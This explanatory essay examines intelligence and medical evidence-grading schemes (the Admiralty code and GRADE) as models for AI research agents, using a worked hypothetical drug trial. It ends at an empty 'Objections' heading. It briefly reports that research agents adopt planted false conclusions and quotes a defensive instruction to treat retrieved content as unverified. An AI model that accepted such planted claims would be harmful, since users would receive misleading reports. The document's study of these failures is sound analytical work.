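# Evidence grading schemes from intelligence and medicine as models for how AI research agents update their beliefs

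## What a research agent must settle before it relies on a claim

An evidence grading scheme is a set of rules for judging how far to trust information before acting on it, and for recording that judgement for others to use. Intelligence services and medicine have each built well-known schemes. An officer using the Admiralty code gives a report a letter for its source and a number for its content. A panel of doctors using GRADE rates a whole body of clinical studies on a four-step scale from high to very low. Both schemes suit situations where the person making the decision usually hasn't read the evidence.

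An AI research agent is a language model that plans searches, reads sources, keeps notes and writes a report or takes an action over many steps, usually without anyone checking each claim along the way. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced one of the best known in February 2025. A year later, its users could limit its searches to sites they trusted, which is a very crude grading scheme with two grades. Whether the finer schemes of intelligence and medicine would be good models for such agents depends on what happens to a claim between when the agent finds it and when it relies on it in a report or action.

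### From question to report

Products differ in detail, but according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) they are converging on one loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. Planning means splitting the question into smaller ones. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of these systems, describes agents that write all the sub-questions at once, agents that let each answer shape the next question, and agents that explore a tree and drop the unpromising paths.

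*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a minimal agent that can only search, fetch and stop. A search returns titles, URLs and snippets, and only a fetch returns the page itself. An agent can therefore collect a good deal of apparent evidence without opening any page.

A research agent takes notes as it reads because the raw text soon outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. One model that Yu and colleagues ran averaged between 42 and 62 steps per task, depending on the benchmark. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* explains that a lead agent in Claude Research sends out several search agents in parallel, and another agent handles citations. The lead agent saves its plan to memory at the start. Anthropic, quoted by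 Simon Willison, says this keeps the plan from being lost when the context exceeds 200,000 tokens (word fragments) and the system truncates it.

The agent writes its synthesis from the material it has kept. In the workflow of *DeepSynth-Eval* (2026), a test of long survey writing, the model writes each section from the plan, its own reading notes and the draft of the earlier sections. Some systems then add a reviewer, a second model that criticises the draft. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that this reviewer often has the same evidence trail as the writer, so it can catch contradictions in the draft and still miss a bad source at the start of that trail. The final output is a report or, increasingly, an action, such as cancelling a booking or granting someone access to a server.

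Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, put the loop into symbols. Before step *t* the agent has a research state *s*, which holds the plan, the evidence so far and its own intermediate analyses. It picks an action *a* (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), gets an output *o*, and folds that output into a new state:

*s*ₜ = *U*(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

The agent writes its report from its last state alone, *r* = *G*(*s*_T), so a doubt dropped from an earlier state can't appear in the report unless the model happens to raise it again. The agent also uses the same update rule for web pages and its own analysis, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them afterwards.

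### One trial, four documents

In a hypothetical case, a user asks an agent whether a drug reduces hospital admissions. The agent finds a conference abstract of one randomised trial, in which chance decided which patients got the drug. Twelve of the 60 treated patients went into hospital, compared with 20 of the 60 controls. The agent also finds the sponsor's press release and two news articles that repeat it.

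The risk of admission was 20% with the drug and 33.3% without it, a relative risk of 0.60, or 40% fewer admissions in the treated group. The 95% interval runs from 0.32 to 1.12. It comes from the usual approximation on the logarithmic scale, which goes 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.60 and converts back. The standard error is √(1/12 − 1/60 + 1/20 − 1/60) = 0.316. By the 95% convention, the data are compatible with anything from a 68% cut in the risk of admission to a 12% rise.

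### Where "a source says" drops away

A claim is a single true-or-false statement that a source asserts. "Twelve of the 60 treated patients were admitted to hospital" is a claim about the trial. "The drug reduces admissions" is a claim about patients in general, most of whom were not in the trial.

A working assumption is a claim that later steps treat as settled without checking it again. Suppose the agent writes in its notes, "Drug cuts admissions by 40% (four sources)". It then looks up what an admission costs, multiplies to estimate the savings, and recommends the drug on that basis. Even if the arithmetic is correct, the agent never goes back to the abstract after writing the note, so its recommendation ignores the interval around the 40% estimate.

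The change can happen before the agent has read any source. Yu and colleagues use the term "surface-level skimming" for when an agent relies on search snippets and never opens the source. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, they found it in 17 of 100 tasks with one model and 20 of 100 with another. An AI judge did the labelling. Stronger models have since replaced both of those tested, so the rate has probably changed, but any agent whose search tool returns snippets can still make this mistake.

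An agent is more likely to lose a claim's qualifications when it takes notes. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) gives an example in which an agent hears that "someone said Alice was promoted this morning". Its memory stores that Alice received administrator status on a particular date, and a later step gives her access she never had. A check for invented facts would pass the note, because it kept the claim and left out only that it was hearsay. How often this happens depends on the material. In small samples labelled by one person, lost qualifications of this sort explained 11 of 20 misleading notes from conversations built around hearsay, but only 2 of 29 from business email. Most of the misleading email notes contained claims that were wrong or that the model had made up or inferred.

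Compression removes hedges because they look like padding. In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon (2026) wrote 60 claims in two forms, one with the doubt in a bracketed aside and the other with labelled fields for claim, source, certainty and date. A model then compressed the notes, eight at a time, into 25 or 12 words. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the doubt survived in 30% of the labelled notes and 14% of the bracketed ones. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it survived in 56% and 41% respectively. Even with labels, Haiku lost the doubt in most notes. A letter-and-number grade would also be a labelled field, though Kwon did not test one.

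An agent can also mistake a tool's opinion for an observation. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, describe agents that call an "expert" that is actually a second language model. Its opinion comes back labeled "tool result", just as a database reading would, and the agent treats it as an observation. They argue that how information arrived is no reason to believe it, and that tools that observe the world need a different type from tools that generate text. The argument is conceptual and not backed by measurements, and their types don't fit web pages well, because fetching the abstract is an observation of the abstract, not of the patients. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) handles that case better. It uses categories from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy to sort an agent's claims into direct quotation of a tool's output, inference,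 testimony from a website, absence of results, and claims with no basis. The agent could then say it saw that the abstract reports 12 admissions, but it would have only the abstract's testimony that the admissions happened.

### Changing a belief, and what counts as a second source

Belief updating means changing the probability given to a claim when new evidence arrives. A belief here is the probability an agent gives a claim, whether stated in words or numbers or shown by what the agent does next. It need not imply an inner life. Many agents have no good place to store these probabilities. The memory systems in the survey by Shi and colleagues do revise their contents, but mostly by editing entries rather than adjusting probabilities. One system adds or rewrites entries, and another marks an old fact with the date a newer one replaced it.

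*Belief Memory* (2026) explains that a memory storing only the favoured conclusion gives the agent little reason to test the alternatives. If the agent has recorded that an online service failed, it tends not to try the service again, and so never sees the evidence that it is back. An agent that has recorded "drug works" may likewise stop looking for a trial in which it didn't.

One remedy is to pass on the rival answers along with the preferred one. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each answer a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and uses a learned rule to adjust them as evidence comes in. On a set of yes/no questions, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 0.83 with this method, against 0.79 with the best of four others. The result suggests that an agent recovers from early mistakes more easily when it has kept its alternatives, though answering short questions is very different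 from writing a research report.

Later sources do not always add new evidence. Independent corroboration is support from a second source that does not depend on the first. The two news articles depend on the press release, so the agent learns from them only that the release exists and that two editors printed it. They add no patient data, and neither does agreement from a second model that has read the same four documents. Research agents do adopt planted false conclusions. As one defence, Zhu and colleagues tried instructing agents to treat everything retrieved as unverified until corroborated, and to rest the main conclusions on primary sources or independent reliable evidence. To follow that instruction, an agent has to work out which sources copied from which, and it cannot do that by counting web pages.

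### Four questions that are easy to run together

"It was in a good journal, so it's true, so we should act on it" combines several judgements. One is source reliability, which depends mainly on what the source, such as a conference, sponsor or newspaper, has got right and wrong before.

An agent must judge how credible a particular report is separately from how reliable its source is, because careful sources sometimes pass on false reports and careless ones sometimes pass on true ones. Credibility rests mainly on corroboration and on fit with what is already known. Automated systems tend to judge a report by its source instead. For example, Shi and colleagues' survey describes methods that give a passage more weight if it comes from a top journal than if it comes from an unverified blog. Even a sound paper is no help if it did not find what the agent cites it for. Rasheed and colleagues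 keep source reliability separate from entailment strength, which is how far the cited passage supports the sentence that relies on it.

The agent must judge how strong the evidence is as a whole, not just rate each document. In the drug case it has four documents but only one trial, with 32 admissions among 120 patients, and a fifth article about the release would not change those numbers. Ten reputable reports of ten small trials might together give a firm answer or an unclear one, and the agent could not tell which by rating each report separately.

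How sure one must be before acting depends on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could reverse it, so the evidence alone cannot settle the question. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a standard for agents that carry out instructions. For example, if a user asks the agent to cancel "the" reservation under a name and the search returns two, the agent may cancel once it has seen that only one fits, once the user has said which one, or if it discloses its doubt while the cancellation can still be undone. The standard treats evidence as the set of situations that could have produced what the agent observed, and a claim is settled when it is true in all of them.

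That standard works for reservations but is too strict for medicine, because no trial, however large, rules out every situation in which the drug is useless. The agent has to accept less certainty there, and how much it needs depends on what will be done with the claim. A user can correct a sentence in a briefing next week, but taking patients off another treatment is harder to reverse, so the same four documents might be enough evidence to include the sentence but not to switch the patients' treatment.

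### Five views of how evidence should govern belief

The main proposals differ over which of these judgements an agent should make explicit, and in what form, though a designer could combine them. The Admiralty code rates the source and the report separately, so that a source's reputation doesn't make a doubtful report look credible. GRADE rates the whole body of evidence, since a decision about treatment should rest on everything known and not on the most striking study. Intelligence analysts state separately how probable a judgement is (likelihood) and how well founded that probability is (confidence). Forecasters and Bayesians would rather use numerical probabilities, which new evidence can raise or lower by a definite amount. Some designers of agents would record where each claim came from and have ordinary rule-based software hold back unsupported claims, however confident the model's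 wording is.

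## Rating the source and the report separately: the Admiralty code

The Royal Navy's Naval Intelligence Division developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War to grade incoming reports. Ewen Montagu, an officer in the division, credited it to the director, John Godfrey. Murstad and O'Connor's *Enhance Your Cyber Threat Intelligence with the Admiralty System* explains that the navy wanted a uniform scheme so that staff could compare reports of the same observation that arrived weeks or months apart. The code also suited a service that kept its sources secret, because a letter on the report showed readers how far to trust a source without revealing who it was. One Admiralty instruction told staff never to discuss the nature of a source on paper, and to ask a senior officer verbally if they needed to know.

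NATO later adopted the code. The 2003 edition of *STANAG 2511*, a standardisation agreement on intelligence reports, contained both scales. NATO withdrew that agreement in July 2013, and the scales now appear in AJP-2.1, part of its joint intelligence doctrine. Much of the literature still quotes the 2003 wording, and the US Army's field manual has its own wording.

### The two scales

The criteria below paraphrase the NATO and Army versions. *A Semantic-Based Model to Assess Information for Intelligence* (Besombes, Cholvy and Dragos, 2012) reproduces the NATO version, and *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024) prints one close to the Army's.

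| Source reliability | NATO, 2003 | US Army |
|---|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | Tried and trusted; users can depend on it | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competence; always reliable so far |
| B: usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some doubt in particular cases | Minor doubt; mostly valid information so far |
| C: fairly reliable | Used occasionally; deserves some confidence | Some doubt; has given valid information before |
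| D: not usually reliable | Unreliable more often than not | Significant doubt; has given valid information before |
| E: unreliable | Has proved unworthy of any confidence | Lacks authenticity, trustworthiness and competence; record of invalid information |
| F: cannot be judged | Never used before | No basis for a judgement |

| Information credibility | NATO, 2003 | US Army |
|---|---|---|
| 1: confirmed | Certainly comes from a different source than the existing information | Other independent sources confirm it; consistent with other information |
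| 2: probably true | Independence not guaranteed, but earlier reports are good and numerous enough to make it likely | Not confirmed; consistent with other information |
| 3: possibly true | Too little confirmation for a 2, but no conflict with the target's known behaviour | Not confirmed; agrees with some other information |
| 4: doubtful | Tends to conflict with earlier reports or known behaviour | Not confirmed; possible; no other information on the subject |
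| 5: improbable | Contradicts earlier reports, or conflicts markedly with known behaviour | Not confirmed; other information contradicts it |
| 6: cannot be judged | No known behaviour to compare it with | No basis for a judgement |

The two versions differ most at grade 4. Under NATO's wording, a 4 means that the report tends to conflict with what is already known. Under the Army's, it can mean that nothing else is known on the subject, which NATO would grade as a 6. The Army manual's criteria, unlike NATO's, also include whether the report is logical in itself.

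Icard describes F and 6 as grades for when the precondition for judging fails, so neither is the bottom of its scale. An E source has a bad record, whereas an F source has no record that the grader can use. An excellent witness who has never reported before starts at F, and software that sorts the letters alphabetically will rank that witness below a known liar. Murstad and O'Connor also use 6 for reports that nobody has assessed yet. That is convenient, but a reader then can't tell whether an analyst found no basis for a judgement or never looked.

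### Encoding and decoding

The collector or officer who first evaluates a report encodes it, which means assigning the code. An analyst who took no part in the encoding often decodes it, which means reading the code and deciding how much weight to give the report. If the encoder trusts the source completely but finds the report only possibly true, the analyst receives an A3.

Under NATO doctrine, as Icard quotes it, reliability and credibility "must be considered independently of each other". If the officer rating a report raises its credibility number because the source is good, an analyst who looks at both ratings counts the source's reputation twice. Officers find it hard to keep the two ratings separate, and in field exercises their reliability letters and credibility numbers mostly matched.

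The analyst sees only the rating, not the reasons behind it, even when the encoder is careful. A rating of C might describe an honest source who doesn't understand the subject or an expert with a motive to lie, and the analyst would want to check different things in each case. The same doctrine requires reports to separate facts from interpretations, but as Icard points out, the code has no way to mark the difference.

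People also disagree about what the grades mean. The newsletter writer pangearesearch, in *The Admiralty Code / NATO 6x6 System*, takes B2 to mean that a report comes from a source with a strong record and fits other reporting, but has no independent confirmation yet. Murstad and O'Connor say that with B2 or above "other folks are backing it up", although they define a 2 as "not yet confirmed". An analyst who learned the code from the first quotation would treat unconfirmed reports as confirmed.

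### Why its users like it

The main argument for two ratings is that a source's record can conflict with the evidence for its latest report. An A5 is a report from the best available source that contradicts everything else on file. An E1 is a report from a proven liar that independent sources confirm. An analyst would want to know about both and would handle them very differently. A single averaged scale would give both a middling 3, and neither would attract attention.

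The code is also short enough to stay attached to a report as it moves between offices and databases. This suits research agents, which have to compress their notes. Murstad and O'Connor add that it gives teams a common language, so a colleague elsewhere knows what a B2 is without asking. They warn strongly against adapting the criteria to local needs, because the same grade could then mean different things to different teams. The warning is sound, although the NATO and Army versions already differ slightly.

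Analysts of cyber threats (hackers, their tools and their targets) already use the code in machine-readable form. MISP, an open-source platform for sharing information about these threats, includes it as a set of tags. Murstad and O'Connor suggest a rule that automatically escalates anything rated B2 or higher, though they caution that this requires a high level of trust. The rule is also ambiguous, because the code rates the source and the report separately and so doesn't rank every combination in a single order. If "B2 or higher" means at least B for the source and at least 2 for the report, only A1, A2, B1 and B2 pass, and a C1 report is excluded even though independent sources have confirmed it.

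OpenCTI's *Reliability and Confidence*, the documentation for another threat intelligence platform, gives an example in which an organisation has rated a provider B based on their history together. The provider sends a report on ransomware, and an analyst who specialises in cybercrime rates its content 2. A technical analyst sees both ratings and concludes that the report's details are probably worth considering. The letter and the number come from different people, which seems a better way to keep them independent than telling one person to judge them separately.

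Unlike the code, the software merges credibility into a "confidence" score from 0 to 100 because, according to its documentation, using two separate ratings is an advanced practice for most teams. Users can put the Admiralty labels on that score, or choose labels for how the source came to know something: told, induced, deduced or witnessed. The score also restricts changes to entries, so a data feed with a confidence ceiling of 50 can't overwrite or delete an entry rated 80. Users can also filter out everything whose author is rated below a chosen letter, so analysts may never see reports from low-rated authors.

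### Grading the drug trial

Suppose that, in the hypothetical drug case, earlier abstracts from the conference have often held up, but not always. The agent gives the source a C. Nothing confirms the finding that the drug reduces admissions, and nothing known about the drug conflicts with it, so the agent gives the finding a 3.

The sponsor's press release can't raise the credibility grade from 3 to 1. Grade 1 requires certainty that the information comes from a different source, but the release and the two news articles that repeat it all describe the same trial.

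The abstract does not qualify for grade 2. That grade covers reports whose independence nobody can guarantee, but the agent knows that these documents share one origin. Grade 2 also requires earlier evidence strong enough to make the finding likely, such as good trials of similar drugs, and the agent has none. The abstract therefore stays at C3 however many newspapers pick up the story. An agent that failed to trace the articles back to the release might give it a 2, and one that only counted web pages would give it a 1.

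A second trial, by a different team with different patients, could bring the claim's rating to 1. Even then, the rating would apply to "the drug reduces admissions", not to the figure of 40%. The code doesn't record the wide interval around that figure. An abstract reporting the same result in 12,000 patients could also be rated C3.

### Objections and replies

**New sources have no record.** Under NATO's wording, the letter is based on a source's past use, and most sources have not been used enough to support a rating. *From Unreliable Sources*, a philosophical critique of intelligence methods, argues that there are often too few comparable past reports for their success rate to be meaningful. An adversary can also manipulate the record by supplying many true but trivial reports to earn a good letter, then slipping in one damaging lie.

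Defenders can reply that F exists for sources without a record, and that an F source's report can still get a useful number. They can also point out that the Army's criteria include competence and authenticity, which a grader can partly judge without a record. Murstad and O'Connor recommend grading a source afresh for each topic and revising the letters regularly. That helps with sources that are good on only one subject, but it leaves fewer past reports behind each letter. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source* notes that websites get taken over or spoofed, so a site's record may not belong to its present owner. A research agent that applied the scale honestly would probably give most pages an F, and the letter would then do little to separate them.

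**A report's grade can depend on the order in which reports arrive.** The first report of an event can't be graded 1 ("confirmed") because nothing yet confirms it. A second, independent report can get a 1, but the first keeps its old grade until somebody revises it. If the first report is false, a true one that contradicts it may get a 5. Besombes and colleagues point out that a report can qualify for both a 1 and a 5 if several sources support it but it conflicts with something already on file. They add that sources can agree and all be wrong.

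The obvious reply is to regrade everything whenever a report comes in, which is tedious for people and easy for software. Besombes and colleagues propose a model that does this. Each report starts with a score *v* between 0 and 1, equal to the reliability of its source. A human operator judges how far each other report supports it, as a number *α* from −1 (contradicts) to +1 (confirms). The model then computes:

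new score = ½ × (1 + the average of *α* × *v* over all reports with *α* other than 0)

The formula treats a report as supporting itself, so the abstract alone, with a starting score of 0.5, would come out at 0.75. Adding the press release at 0.5 and the two newspapers at 0.8 each, all with *α* = 1, raises the average to 0.65 and the abstract's score to 0.825, although no new patients have been studied. The operator can prevent this by entering 0 for the copies, but has to know that they are copies. *Quantitative Information Evaluation* similarly criticizes military doctrine for giving too little attention to relations between sources that report the same thing.

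When sources are independent, their agreement can be much stronger evidence than their reliability letters suggest. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of two people who can't remember a seven-digit code but guess the same number. The probability of a match by chance is one in ten million, so if the analyst can also rule out a shared source, such as a well-known taxi number, the number is almost certainly right. This argument only works when the answer is hard to guess by luck, since two people guessing at random whether a drug works would agree half the time.

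**The code has no rule for combining the two ratings.** An analyst can't use it to decide whether a B3 is stronger than a C2. *From Unreliable Sources* treats credibility as the probability of the claim before the new report, and reliability as how probable the report would be if the claim were true. On this reading, an analyst should combine the two by Bayes' rule. Others have proposed different rules. Icard starts from credibility and adjusts it for reliability, while Besombes and colleagues start from reliability and adjust it based on other reports.

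Leaving out a rule for combining the two grades is reasonable when a person reads them. The reader knows what the decision is and how serious a mistake would be, and a single score would hide the difference between an A5 and an E1. The omission is harder to defend for an agent that acts on the grades, because any threshold for acting is already a rule for combining them, even if its designer didn't think of it that way.

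**A web page has several sources.** The code rates a source with a single letter, but a page has an author, a publisher and an origin for its information. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) lists 77 comments from reviewers who flagged web sources, and their objections covered all three. One reviewer thought an outlet was not reputable enough. Another called a politician respected but rejected his article because it cited no sources. Several asked for the primary source.

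*From Unreliable Sources* recommends tracing information back to its origin and multiplying the reliabilities along the way. Information with a reliability of 0.5, passed on by someone with a reliability of 0.9, ends up at 0.45. A story in a good newspaper is therefore no more reliable than the press release it repeats. OpenCTI partly allows for this, since a report that arrives through a provider can have a separate reliability rating for its original author. An agent could do the same for the news articles in the drug case, with perhaps a B for the newspaper, an F for an unfamiliar reporter and a C for the conference abstract behind the story. It would have to find the abstract first, and it would need more than two characters to record all three ratings.

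## Rating a whole body of evidence: GRADE

Under the Admiralty code, the abstract about the hypothetical drug would be a C3 whether the trial had 120 patients or 12,000. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) takes the number of patients into account. Its users rate all the studies of a treatment's effect on one outcome together, without considering the reputation of the journals that published them.

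The GRADE Working Group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration to fix the shortcomings of grading systems in health care (*What is GRADE?*). There were many such systems, and a doctor who had learned one could easily misread a guideline that used another. The group set out a single replacement in *Grading quality of evidence and strength of recommendations* (2004). *GRADE* (Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues, 2008) gives hormone replacement therapy after the menopause as an example of what can go wrong when guideline panels ignore the quality of evidence. Observational studies, which compare people who happened to take a treatment with people who didn't, had suggested that it protected women's hearts. Large randomised trials later did not find that protection.

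More than 120 organisations now use or endorse GRADE. Its official manual, GRADEpro's *GRADE Book*, should fully replace an older handbook by the end of 2026. Core GRADE, a series of seven BMJ papers from 2025, covers only the essentials. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt et al., 2025) explains that two decades of papers had left the guidance badly organised and partly out of date.

### The question and the threshold

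Users of GRADE first write down a question in four parts: the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. In the first Core GRADE paper, Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues (2025) also ask them to consider whether the effect might differ between groups of patients.

Reviewers rate the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same trials can be sound on one outcome and weak on another. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The certainty of the evidence is high that stockings prevent symptomless clots in deep veins. It is moderate for clots in surface veins, because the results don't rule out a small increase. It is low for swelling, because the investigators used an unvalidated measure and knew who had worn the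 stockings.

Raters also have to decide which claim they are rating, usually that the true effect lies beyond some threshold. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two thresholds: no effect, or the minimal important difference, which is the smallest change that patients would consider important. The choice can alter the rating. In one review, corticosteroids for pneumonia prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. A rater would not mark this evidence down for imprecision if the threshold were no effect or a minimal important difference of 5 deaths per 1,000, but would if the minimal important difference were 10. If an agent copies a GRADE level into its notes without the threshold, the level loses part of its meaning.

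### Five reasons to rate down

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty. Evidence from non-randomised studies starts at low, because the patients who got the treatment may have differed from those who didn't in ways that affect the outcome. Researchers call this confounding, and statistical adjustment may not remove all of it. Raters then consider five reasons to lower the level. A serious problem lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, down to a minimum of very low.

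**Risk of bias** comes from flaws in how investigators ran their studies. For example, staff may have been able to foresee which group the next patient would join, or many patients may have dropped out. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has raters sort the studies into low and high risk and check how much each group contributes to the pooled result. If the high-risk studies carry more than about 55% to 65% of the weight, raters normally lower the rating by one level. Otherwise they compare the two groups' results. In another review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, treatment shortened hospital stays by one day in the low-risk trials and by 4.4 days in the high-risk trials. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating.

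**Inconsistency** is unexplained disagreement between studies. Raters look at how far apart the estimates are, whether their intervals overlap, and whether they fall on the same side of the threshold. They can also use I², the percentage of the variation between studies that chance doesn't explain, but it can mislead when the studies are precise. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) describes 13 trials of a painkilling injection after knee surgery with an I² of about 95%, which suggests serious inconsistency. Yet 12 of the 13 favoured the injection, so a rater asking only whether it works would not lower the rating. A rater asking whether it reduces pain by at least 10 points out of 100 would lower the rating by one level, because eight trials reached that threshold and five did not.

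**Indirectness** is a mismatch between the question and the studies. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 5*, say that ordinary differences in patients' age or ethnic background seldom justify rating down, since relative effects rarely vary much between such groups. Surrogate outcomes are more worrying. For kidney patients at risk of fractures, a trial might be rated down two levels if it measured only calcium and phosphate in the blood, but one level if it measured bone density, which probably predicts fractures better.

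**Imprecision** depends mainly on the 95% interval. If the interval crosses the chosen threshold, raters lower the rating by at least one level, and usually by two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm. When raters are unsure, they can try describing the result with "likely" and then with "may". If "likely" sounds too confident and "may" sounds right, two levels is probably correct.

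An interval that stays clear of the threshold can still mislead when the effect is implausibly large, because early reports of large effects often fail to replicate. Raters then compare the number of patients with the optimal information size, which is how many patients a single well-planned trial would need. They usually allow a 5% chance of a false positive and a 20% chance of missing a real effect, and assume that the treatment cuts the risk by a modest 20% or 25%. If *p*₁ is the risk in the control group and *p*₂ the reduced risk, a common approximation is:

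patients per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In the drug case, *p*₁ is 0.333, and a 25% reduction makes *p*₂ 0.25. The formula gives about 463 patients per group, or 926 altogether, but the trial had 120.

**Publication bias** arises when disappointing results stay unpublished. Guyatt, Wang and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable, and of those, 22 went unpublished and 11 were published as positive. Raters can seldom see which results are missing, so they look for signs, such as when all the available trials are small and funded by industry, or when small trials with poor results are conspicuously absent.

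### Rating up, and the four levels

Raters can also raise the level, but they rarely do so except for non-randomised studies. They may raise it by one for a relative risk above 2 or below 0.5, and by two for a relative risk above 5 or below 0.2, because confounding is unlikely to produce effects that large. For example, Guyatt and colleagues would raise the evidence linking front sleeping to sudden infant death by one level, since the odds were about 4.5 times higher than for back sleeping.

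A dose-response gradient, in which higher doses go with larger effects, can also raise the rating, but another cause can produce the same pattern. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee. Smoking turned out to be the cause, and heavy smokers also drank more coffee.

The last reason is opposing confounding, which means that any likely bias would have made the effect look smaller. If doctors gave a drug mainly to their sickest patients and those patients still did better than patients who didn't get it, the drug's real benefit is probably larger than it appears. Schünemann and colleagues include this reason, but Core GRADE leaves it out for simplicity.

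The meanings in this table follow BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, and the wording is adapted from Core GRADE 2.

| Certainty | Meaning | How to word a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| High | Raters are very confident that the true effect is similar to the estimate | The drug reduces admissions |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | The drug likely reduces admissions |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different | The drug may reduce admissions |
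| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different | We are very uncertain whether the drug reduces admissions |

### Two ratings of the drug trial

Suppose two careful raters, Ana and Ben, grade the drug evidence. Both start at high because the trial was randomised. They can't tell from the abstract whether staff could foresee the next patient's group, whether anyone was blinded or how many patients dropped out, so both take off a level for risk of bias. They take nothing off for inconsistency, since there is only one trial, or for indirectness, since its patients and outcome match the question.

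To judge imprecision, they convert the relative risk into a difference in admissions. At the control group's risk of 33.3%, the best estimate is 13 fewer admissions per 100 patients, and the interval runs from about 23 fewer to 4 more.

Ana thinks a difference of five admissions per 100 would be important to patients. The interval crosses her threshold for benefit but doesn't reach an important harm, so she lowers the rating one level, to low. Ben thinks even two admissions per 100 would be important. By his threshold, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, so he lowers the rating two levels, to very low. Neither has made a mistake; they disagree about how bad it is to be admitted to hospital, which can't be determined from the abstract.

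The trial falls far short of the optimal information size, but this doesn't affect either rating, because the interval already crosses both thresholds. Ben could also have reached a rating of very low by suspecting publication bias, since the sponsor has an interest in the result. CLARITY Research's *Core GRADE*, a page of answers to users' questions, says that raters may suspect publication bias even when they have only one study.

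Another answer on that page concerns two trials with a pooled relative risk of 0.88 and an interval from 0.75 to 1.13, whose upper end is almost the same as the drug trial's. The advice is to lean towards taking off two levels, because the interval includes a 13% rise in risk, which is a substantial possibility of harm. But if the rater has already taken off a level for another reason and very low seems too harsh overall, taking off one is acceptable. By that reasoning, Ben could change his rating to low and keep his view of the interval.

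### From certainty to a recommendation

A panel that has rated the evidence still has to decide what to recommend. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) has panels weigh the benefits against the harms and burdens, and consider the certainty of the evidence and what patients value. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity matter most in decisions about a whole population.

The recommendation is either strong or conditional (also called weak). A strong recommendation implies that all or almost all informed patients would make the same choice, while a conditional one implies that their choices would differ, so doctor and patient should decide together. Even high-certainty evidence can lead to a conditional recommendation if the benefits and harms are closely balanced.

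Panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* lists five exceptions:

| Situation | Example of a strong recommendation |
|---|---|
| Possible benefit in a life-threatening illness | For oseltamivir in avian influenza |
| Uncertain benefit, established harm | Against azathioprine with corticosteroids in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis |
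| Apparently similar benefits, one option clearly safer or cheaper | For antibacterial treatment over radiotherapy in an early stomach lymphoma linked to *H. pylori* |
| Benefits known to be similar, one option possibly more harmful | Against newer oral anticoagulants for women planning pregnancy |
| Possible catastrophic harm | Against testosterone for men with prostate cancer |

In each case the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong. Avian influenza kills many patients and had no effective alternative treatment, so recommending oseltamivir needlessly would do little harm, while wrongly withholding it could lead to deaths. In the other four situations, the panel favours the option with less known or suspected harm.

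An agent that acted only on evidence of at least moderate certainty would get some of these cases badly wrong. It would withhold oseltamivir from patients with avian influenza. It might also recommend testosterone to a man with prostate cancer, because the evidence that testosterone improves quality of life is better than the evidence that it spreads the cancer. The hypothetical drug doesn't clearly fit any of the five situations, and nobody has yet weighed its harms, so a panel would probably make a conditional recommendation at most.

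### The case for GRADE

Under GRADE, the press release and two news articles can't narrow the interval or raise the rating, because they only repeat the trial's result. *GRADE guidelines* (2011), a paper on inconsistency, explains that raters may mark evidence down when studies conflict but don't mark it up when they agree. New trials help by adding patients, which narrows the interval. If the drug trial had found the same percentages in 12,000 patients, the interval would run from about 0.56 to 0.64, and Ana and Ben would both rate the evidence moderate. An agent would still have to notice when two papers describe the same trial, because counting those patients twice would make the interval falsely narrow.

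Raters also give a reason for every downgrade. *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) describes evidence profiles, which are tables that record the reasons for each rating. Schünemann and colleagues recommend that two people rate the evidence independently and then agree on a rating. They also suggest explaining a decision not to rate down if readers might question it.

Recording the reasons for a rating makes it easier to correct. If the full paper turns out to describe sound methods, a rater can restore the level lost for risk of bias and leave the rest alone. The reasons also help an agent decide what to do next. If a rating is low because the methods are unreported and the interval is wide, the agent can look for the full paper and then for a second trial. It couldn't work out those steps from a rating of "C3" alone.

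### Objections

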